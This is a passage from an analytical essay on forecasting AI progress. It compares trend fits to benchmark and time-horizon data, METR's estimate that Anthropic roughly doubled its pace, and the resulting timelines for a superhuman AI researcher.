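Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways to check that the answer did not depend on how it selected models. One version kept only record-setting models. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The other two gave a value for every day, either by carrying the latest record forward or by drawing a line from each record to the next.

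A curve with more parameters can always fit its data more closely, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted scores left out of the fit. It fitted the curves to the early part of a series, measured their errors on later scores, then added the next score to the early part and repeated the process.

In the example record, whether a straight line or a quadratic predicts better depends on how far ahead they are tested. Fitted to the five scores up to month 17, the line predicts 34 points for month 22 and the quadratic predicts 41. The true score is 36, so the line is closer. For month 24, the line predicts 37 and the quadratic predicts 47. The true score is 44, so the quadratic is closer. An analyst who saw both results before choosing how far ahead to test could make either one come out better. Epoch AI avoided this by choosing six months as its main test distance in advance.

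The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line fitted to the data from 2023 onwards. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

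On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the trend.

Epoch AI could not settle on one curve. It tested each ranking by dropping single observations or blocks of days and checking whether another curve then came out ahead. For each measure, several accelerating curves did about as well as the reasoning split. The choice matters a lot to a forecaster, because under the reasoning split progress moved to a faster but steady pace in 2024, while under a quadratic or an exponential it is still speeding up.

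The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, which the tests could not remove. Epoch AI included it because reasoning models were known by 2026 to have changed the trend. Nobody fitting curves in June 2024, when the ECI tests begin, could have drawn a separate line for models that did not yet exist. The test periods overlap heavily. Fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, so the many test errors amount to only a few independent trials.

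The cause is uncertain too. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also began to use more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, so the split cannot separate the effects of these changes. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models. Epoch AI warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

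### Four curves through the same results

The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* works from the individual tasks behind each time horizon. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a trend to them. The post does both in one calculation, so uncertainty about the tasks carries over into the forecast. It also allows tasks that take humans equally long to differ in difficulty for an AI.

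Four growth curves for ability fitted the results almost equally well: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The next table gives the dates when the first three reach two very long horizons at 50% success, with 95% ranges in brackets. Some forecasters associate the 125-year horizon with AI that can fully automate coding.

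| Curve | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The curve that levels off almost never reaches either horizon. Among the other curves, the choice of curve moves the average date for reaching the one-month horizon by ten months and the 125-year horizon by two and a half years. Fitting a curve with a finite end date did not help, because the data barely changed the range assumed for that date.

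Epoch AI did find strong evidence of acceleration in the same measure, but its series starts in 2023, well before the trend bent, so it could compare a slow period with a fast one. The post's main data start at roughly the bend and cover mostly the fast period, which was too short to show whether the pace was still rising. When the post added METR's older models, the bend became visible, but no smooth curve followed it well, and the four curves still fitted about as well as one another.

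The older results were harder to use because METR had changed its tasks and software. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, while others, such as GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the software that runs the tests.

The two analyses also tested their curves differently. The post's main score measures how well a curve predicts one result when the fit includes all the others, so it mostly tests how well the curve fills gaps within the record. Epoch AI's method always predicts later data from earlier data, which is closer to what a forecaster has to do.

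The same task results can support very different estimates of what a model can do now. The post argued that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long, because a few unusually hard tasks lower the success rate at each length. A METR researcher replied that METR's method already reflects much of that variation, and compared METR's estimate of 42 minutes for one recent model with the post's estimate of five minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

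The statistician suspected that the gap came from tasks whose human times were estimates. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had finished them. The post treated the estimates as exact, so errors in them looked like differences in difficulty. According to the post, treating human times as known made all its date ranges too narrow.

A tenfold error in the current level would shift the forecast dates by only about 14 months if capability doubled every 4.3 months, as the post estimates. In the post's tables, switching to the stricter 80% success threshold delays the one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

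### A sigmoid that had already turned

METR's original study reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would not begin to flatten until far in the future. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) defended the sigmoid with a fit to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point, where a sigmoid stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025, so by this curve the slowdown had already begun.

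Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the sigmoid to minimise that error on the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. The error on the raw scale depends almost entirely on the few recent models with horizons of an hour or more, and GPT-2's two-second horizon has almost no effect on it. On the log scale, each doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

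They also proposed a reason for a plateau. In their second model, capability is the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the reasoning added to it, each following its own sigmoid. The basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared. Reasoning kept overall progress going but would pass its own inflection point in June 2026, after which progress would level off unless another breakthrough arrived.

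Ge and colleagues proved that a product of several staggered sigmoids can look roughly exponential for a long time before it flattens. Their proof uses a simplified model in which the growth rate can only fall, because each technology contributes less as it matures. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the time horizon has been doubling faster in recent years. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because reasoning switches on partway through.

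The errors of the fitted versions are also poor evidence for the sigmoid shape. The version with exponential components had an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's simple exponential, even though it includes METR's curve as a special case when the contribution of reasoning is close to zero. It did worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and failures on tasks instead of to the horizons, so the fitting method alone can produce differences this large.

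Later models quickly exceeded the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid. *tdko's Shortform* gives METR's mid-2025 time-horizon estimates as about 90 minutes for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection, so a curve with its inflection near those models in June 2025 would level off at about three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the data ended, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out four days before the date on the paper, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end of that range is still well above the three-hour ceiling.

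These results do not refute the two-technology model, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. By then METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 provide a better test, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. The model's defenders could reply that a new breakthrough had arrived, as the model allows. To make the model testable, they would need to say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, which is the same problem as defining a leap.

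People who extrapolated the exponential also made large errors, but in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already looked much too conservative.

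### Borrowing strength from other records

When a single series is too short, a forecaster can pool it with others. Erdil and Sevilla's 2023 study of record improvements is an early example using AI benchmarks. Its data end in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts are out of date, but the method still applies.

Erdil and Sevilla assumed that improvements shrink in a regular way as records accumulate. If $R_t$ is the error rate of the $t$-th record on benchmark $c$, their model is

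$$\log\big(\operatorname{logit}R_{t}-\operatorname{logit}R_{t+1}\big)=\alpha_c+\beta_c\log t+\varepsilon$$

The logit is the log-odds, which stretches the scale near a perfect score. The number $\alpha_c$ sets the size of the early improvements, $\beta_c$ sets how fast later ones shrink, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.

The pooling also assumes that the values of $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ for different benchmarks are drawn from shared bell curves, which are estimated from all the benchmarks together. A benchmark with few records then gets values close to the average, while one with many can depart further from it.

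The video game records that they studied first show how strong this pull is. There the typical second record cut the time by about 12%, and the typical eleventh by less than 1%. If the improvements shrank at the same rate in every game, the weight given to a game's own data in estimating its $\alpha$ would be

$$w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of improvements, $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\alpha$ between games and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Their estimates were 0.075 and 0.80. A game with three improvements would get 22% of its estimate from its own data and 78% from the other games. With 30 improvements, its own share would rise to 74%.

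Pooling helped most where records were short. The next table compares the average errors in predicting the size of later improvements.

| Records per game used to fit the pooled model | Predicting no improvement | Separate model for each game | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.55% | 3.54% | 3.29% |
| 10 | 3.33% | 3.22% | 3.20% |
| 30 | 1.36% | 1.25% | 1.27% |

With three records per game, the separate models barely beat the assumption that nothing would improve, even though each prediction could use every earlier record in the game. The pooled model used only the first three records and did clearly better. With 30 records per game, the pooled model no longer had an advantage.

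Pooling was more necessary for the AI benchmarks than for the games, because the benchmarks averaged fewer than four improvements each. The pooled model again beat a forecast of no change. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from saturated and that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. The benchmark series were too short to show whether improvements shrank exponentially or as a power of the record number.

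Pooling works only if the series are similar enough. Data from a face-recognition benchmark can improve the forecast for a translation benchmark if records on both tend to shrink in similar ways, but will make it worse if they don't. The statistical model also treats the noise in different series as independent. One new AI system can set records on dozens of benchmarks in a week, so 435 benchmarks provide much less evidence than 435 independent ones would.

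The model also leaves out sudden changes of pace. Erdil and Sevilla saw such breaks in a few of the games but never two in the same game, so they had too little data to model them. More benchmarks would not solve this problem for AI. If reasoning models raised the pace on all benchmarks in 2024, pooling a hundred of them would still give a forecaster only one break to learn from.

The ECI pools data differently, by joining many benchmarks, each useful for only a short time, into one series long enough to show a change of slope.

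### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders see only the models a developer releases, but in 2026 METR was able to look at the rest of one developer's series. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they also saw employee surveys and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

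METR estimated from this evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR set the range by judging all the evidence together rather than by a single calculation.

The main public evidence is the AECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4, below the confidence interval. The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because it is calculated for a single choice of models and method.

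According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the figure may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Comparing developers on the AECI is difficult anyway, because few scores link its internal benchmarks to the public ones, as the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes.

Including unreleased models made the acceleration look more persistent. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the public models' scores. The same ambiguity affected the slope ratio for that model. With internal models added, a jump alone explained the scores poorly, and the estimated acceleration factor rose from about 1.7 to 1.9.

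But dprkay noticed that two of the added models share dates with public models, so they are probably early versions of them rather than separate evidence. dprkay also refitted the jump and steeper slope so that the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for that version's help to affect later models. The new slope was then 1.69 times the old one, close to the 1.63 found without the delay.

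METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the source of the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Even with inside access, METR needed more judgement to attribute the speed-up to AI than to measure it.

Readers can't check most of that judgement. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing it would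 have let outsiders form their own view, but because the evidence was so hard to interpret, it might not have narrowed the range much.

Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

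Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold, so a small change in the estimate had consequences that the data could hardly justify. A range from 1.3 to 3 can't show which side of two the true value is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

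If Anthropic's progress between March 2024 and October 2025 was unusually slow, the factor exaggerates how far the company has moved from a normal pace. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less precise. All the scores come from tasks with clear instructions and answers, so the factor may not apply to broader work. Even so, forecasters soon began using the estimate to project dates.

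### Newer models are harder to measure

Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Both findings matter for a speed-up factor because the most recent scores, which most influence whether a trend seems to bend, are now the least certain.

The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. A single estimate this uncertain can fit a trend that has sped up, continued unchanged, or slowed. METR's suite has so few very long tasks that success or failure on a handful of them could move the estimate a long way.

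Adding longer tasks lets the test measure stronger models, but few people can spend weeks on a test task, so METR must more often estimate how long a human would take. The statistician who discussed the forum post recalled that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If the estimates for the longest tasks were all wrong in the same direction, they would distort the recent part of the trend.

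In its November update, METR also tested models on work that requires judgement, and they did much worse than in coding. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the broader tasks and was not surprised by the results.

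A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will speed up AI research also needs to measure work that depends on judgement, such as choosing a research direction. Nobody yet has a long series of scores for this work, so estimates of acceleration mainly describe tasks that a computer can mark.

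## From a speed-up factor to a date

To turn a speed-up factor into a date, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much progress remains before some milestone, and an assumption about how the factor will change along the way. The simplest assumption is that it stays the same. If the milestone is $D$ years away at the old rate of progress and the factor is $\varphi$, the wait is

$$T = \frac{D}{\varphi}$$

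METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was a speed-up factor of about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. A milestone four years away at the old rate would take 3.1 years at a factor of 1.3, 2.0 years at 2 and 1.3 years at 3. Counted from that November, it would arrive in December 2029, November 2028 or March 2028, respectively.

The remaining distance is usually just as uncertain. Suppose the four years could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is about how far METR's range extends on each side of 2. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 1.8, and the two-year wait could be from 1.1 to 3.6 years.

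If a time horizon doubles every $d$ months, it takes $d\log_2(H^*/H_0)$ months to grow from today's $H_0$ to a target $H^*$. An error in today's horizon shifts the date by the same amount for every target, while an error in the doubling time changes the wait proportionally. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%. If horizons double every four months, that would bring every date forward by about two months at most. Going from 12 hours to 2,000, roughly a working year, takes 7.4 doublings, which is about 30 months if each takes four months and about 15 if each takes two.

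### Intervals that shrink by a constant ratio

A forecaster might expect the speed-up to continue, with each interval $r$ times as long as the one before. If the last interval was $L$ and $r$ is below 1, all the future intervals add up to

$$Lr + Lr^2 + Lr^3 + \dots = \frac{Lr}{1-r}$$

In the example record, the intervals fall from 10 months to 2 in three steps, so the average ratio is $(2/10)^{1/3}$, or about 0.585. If that ratio held, the next leap would come 1.2 months after the last recorded one, and infinitely many leaps would occur within 2.8 months of it.

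| Ratio of each interval to the one before | Time that contains all future leaps |
|---|---|
| 0.585 | 2.8 months |
| 0.7 | 4.7 months |
| 0.9 | 18 months |
| 0.95 | 38 months |
| 0.99 | 16.5 years |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The closer the ratio is to 1, the more a small error in it matters, and four intervals are too few to estimate it precisely. The estimate of 0.585 depends only on the first and last intervals. If the intervals are exponentially distributed around a shrinking mean, the 95% range for the ratio is 0.17 to 2.0. A ratio of 0.17 would fit all future leaps into less than two weeks, while a ratio of 2.0 would mean the intervals are getting longer.

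One new leap can also move the end date by years. With the five-point threshold, the intervals up to month 22 are 6, 4, 4, 3 and 5 months. Their average ratio is 0.96, which puts the end date almost nine years after month 22. The leap at month 24 adds an interval of 2 months, which lowers the average ratio to 0.80 and puts the end date eight months after month 24.

The infinite sum is absurd because it includes intervals too short for any developer to train and test a model. With a ratio of 0.585, the tenth future leap would come seven hours after the ninth, and the twentieth two minutes after the nineteenth. The ratio must therefore rise at some point. The random version of this process that Li and colleagues studied has the same problem.

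The speed-up may still be real, and it may not stop soon. Suppose the intervals keep shrinking until they reach one month and then stay there. There would no longer be an end date, but the next year would still contain 11 leaps, compared with an average of two a year so far. A next interval of 1.2 months is also possible. The formula fails for distant leaps, and we can't tell from the record how soon it starts to fail.

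### The time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the company's slope ratios to make a forecast. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, and the blogger chose a middle value of about 3. Time horizons at 50% success had been doubling roughly every three months since 2024, so a threefold speed-up implied a doubling every month. The forecast assumes that growth in time horizons speeds up by the same factor as growth in index scores.

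To estimate the horizon of Mythos Preview itself, the blogger switched to the highest ratio, which implies a doubling every 0.7 months. Two months had passed since Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. That allowed time for 2/0.7, or 2.86, doublings:

$$12 \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

The middle ratio would have given 48 hours and the lowest about 28. The starting point was also uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, which the same 2.86 doublings would turn into 38 to 480 hours.

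In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant took a more direct route, reading the index scores off Anthropic's graph and fitting a straight line between them and the logarithm of the time horizon. The line accounted for more than 99% of the variation among earlier models and predicted a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. Donahue (2026) had published a similar regression in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* on the day of the announcement. It was fitted to 14 reasoning models, accounted for 97.7% of the variation and predicted 16 hours.

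| Estimate for Mythos Preview | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | 87 hours |
| *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* | 40 hours |
| Donahue | 16 hours |
| METR's measurement of an early version | at least 16 hours (95% range 8.5 to 55) |

Two regressions that fitted past models almost perfectly gave predictions that differed by a factor of 2.5. A close fit shows that the line works within the range of the data, but Mythos Preview was outside that range. Nguyen and Fithian found that, for METR tasks that take humans more than 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. This supports a straight line for recent models, but only up to the longest tasks in the suite, which take about 30 hours.

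METR added the early version of Mythos Preview to its public results on 8 May. It gave no exact horizon, because only 5 of its 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR's measured range includes the estimates of 16 and 40 hours but not the estimate of 87 hours, although the finished model may have been better than the version METR tested.

The horizon at 80% success was a better test, since METR had plenty of tasks of the right length. The consultant had predicted 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The measured horizon was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.6, so the model had improved a lot, though less than its index score suggested.

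The blogger then extrapolated further from the 87-hour estimate, assuming seven more monthly doublings in 2026. This gave a horizon of 11,136 hours, or about 5.3 years of full-time work. But almost nine months of the year remained after the announcement, and correcting the number of doublings raises the horizon to about 19 years.

It isn't clear what a horizon of several years would mean. Cotra pointed out that most software projects of that size are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks, which a team can divide up. If so, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on much larger projects, and the horizon would no longer be a good measure of what AI can do. She thought dividing up projects this way would probably not work fully, because doing it well requires understanding the whole project.

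The blogger also entered the one-month doubling time into a public forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. After an adjustment for the starting date, the model predicted full automation of AI research around February 2027. A two-month doubling time moved the date to August. The blogger calls monthly doubling an unlikely hypothetical and says Mythos Preview is probably an outlier.

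The next model's results gave little support to the faster trend. If the horizon had doubled monthly from 87 hours, it would have reached about 350 hours by June, when METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but METR considered the results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance. This is weak evidence against monthly doubling, because the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

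### Cotra's argument from a twofold speed-up

The date depends more on whether the speed-up leads to further speed-up than on its present size. The day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works for METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

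Her argument starts from *effective compute*, the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra progress must come from better methods. If methods used to supply a share $s$ of the growth, they must improve $1 + 1/s$ times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. That is 3 times as fast if $s$ is a half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about how much of it comes from AI.

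Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the present figure to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12.

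The weakest step is the one from labour to progress, where Anthropic's and Ryan Greenblatt's estimates for Mythos Preview differed. If progress depends on labour raised to a fixed power, Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's about 0.40. Another tenfold gain in labour would then speed up progress by a further factor of 1.5 or 2.5, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

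Cotra expects by default that better AI will speed up researchers more and more. If this compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. But she also writes that the remaining ideas are harder, so AI assistance has to keep growing just to maintain the present pace, which means the speed-up won't necessarily compound.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the speed-up factor is $\varphi$ today and doubles every $\tau$ years. The time needed for $D$ years of progress at the old rate is

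$$T = \tau\log_2\left(1 + \frac{D\ln 2}{\varphi\tau}\right)$$

The next table applies the formula to the milestone that is four years away at the old rate.

| Factor today | Factor stays constant | Factor doubles every year | Factor doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 37 months | 20 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 11 months | 9 months |

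METR's range leaves the date uncertain by 21 months if the factor stays constant, and by five months if it doubles every six months. The second forecast looks more precise only because it treats the factor's growth rate as known, when nobody has measured it.

A growth rate can also rise for a while without any feedback. Todd's example is the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share rose. Once Anthropic makes up most of the total, growth should level off near tenfold at best, unless one of the companies speeds up, and extrapolating the rise from 3.2 to 8 would miss that limit.

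### The AI Futures Project's dates

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI.

METR first separated out AI's contribution. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and converted a twofold speed-up into a factor of 1.7 from AI alone. This matches $2^{0.8}$, about 1.74. Raising the ends of METR's range to the same power gives 1.2 and 2.4.

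Then they compared several methods, which made different assumptions about what happens next.

| What the method extrapolates | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
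| Productivity gains reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

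Several of the methods assume no further acceleration from automation and still give dates in 2027, so the conclusion does not rest entirely on compounding. But the methods are not independent, because most rely on information about Anthropic and some use the same reports from its staff. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be temporary, several of the dates will be too early.

The date of February 2027 needs the most caution. Less than three months before giving that date, the group had used the same model to forecast the speed-up, and even Kokotajlo's version put the probability of a factor of 1.7 or more by November at under 4%. To update the forecast, they kept the model and discarded the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimate. This is sound if the model is right and the world has followed one of its less likely paths. If the model's equations are wrong, the remaining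 histories may match the present for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to the future.

The group recognised this problem and looked for errors in the model, but reached no firm conclusion. They also tried adding an estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. This made the predicted dates later, because it implied slower growth than most of the histories that matched only the November estimate.

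### Working data from OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks. He compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks their own staff give to AI systems. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's working horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's.

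The gap was wider still for the best model available on 1 September. Its inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's working horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to the choice of benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them.

METR agrees with part of this. It compares its measured horizons to the work of a new hire who doesn't know the project, and reports that AI systems do much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks grade the work.

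If both horizons grow at the same rate, a gap in level only delays the forecast date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that difference persists, the delay will keep getting longer. Four months is a short period from which to estimate a growth rate, so his evidence about the level is stronger than his evidence about the trend.

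Another possible reply, which Naam discusses, is that some workplace tasks are impossible, perhaps because the request is confused or the necessary data is missing. If 15% of tasks are impossible regardless of length, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's S-shaped curve, going from 80% to 94% shortens the horizon by a factor of four to six, as much as going from 50% to 80%. If 19% of tasks were impossible, the factor would be between 20 and 48, enough to explain the whole gap for matched models. A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain slower growth, though, because it shortens every horizon by the same factor.

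Naam's comparison most weakens forecasts that convert index scores into hours, like the one for Mythos Preview. It weakens the November forecasts less, because they start mainly from the pace of progress at Anthropic, and Naam had little data from Anthropic to compare. He criticises the company for making METR redact its most compelling evidence.

### The least bad model

In 2025, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the original timelines model behind *AI 2027*. A main complaint was that the model had very little empirical support. It gave substantial weight to curves on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last, and titotal considered the chosen curve arbitrary.

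Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He accepted several corrections, paid titotal a $500 bounty, and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. But he defended the general idea of shrinking doubling times. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier for an AI system than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because the first jump requires little new skill. He had put the chance of shrinking doubling times at 45%, before counting any help from AI with the research. Someone who ruled them out but accepted the rest of the model would still get a chance of more than 10% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

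Lifland also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when there are no good data on them. Leaving out automation because nobody can measure it well would mean assuming its effect is zero. He considered the model flawed but still the "least bad" one available, and thought publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it.

Other participants were not satisfied. One argued that if the forecasters use intuition to choose both the curve and the parameters that strongly affect the result, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought the model was useful mainly as a check that the scenario didn't contradict existing trends, and that nobody should treat it as the source of the dates.

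Lifland's defence is a good reason to publish such a model, but being the best available doesn't make its dates reliable. In November 2026, for example, the group's newer model turned out to have badly underestimated the speed-up that METR reported. Everyone could see how large the error was only because the forecasters had published explicit probabilities rather than a vague statement that progress might be fast.

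### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that they mostly underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. This is evidence against the usual argument for ignoring uncertain extrapolations, which is that they exaggerate.

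| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

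The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

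Every forecaster in this field has to choose which trend to extend, and Todd attributes his own errors partly to that choice. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so extending it would have produced better forecasts, even with only about a year of data.

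This is evidence for taking a recent speed-up seriously, but it comes from a single period. The forecasts in the table all depended on whether one fast trend would last, so they amount to much less than four independent tests. They also provide little evidence about whether progress compounds, because steady progress at the faster rate would have exceeded most of them.

The more aggressive forecasts were slightly too early. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events had moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he reviewed. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its start would happen three to ten months late.
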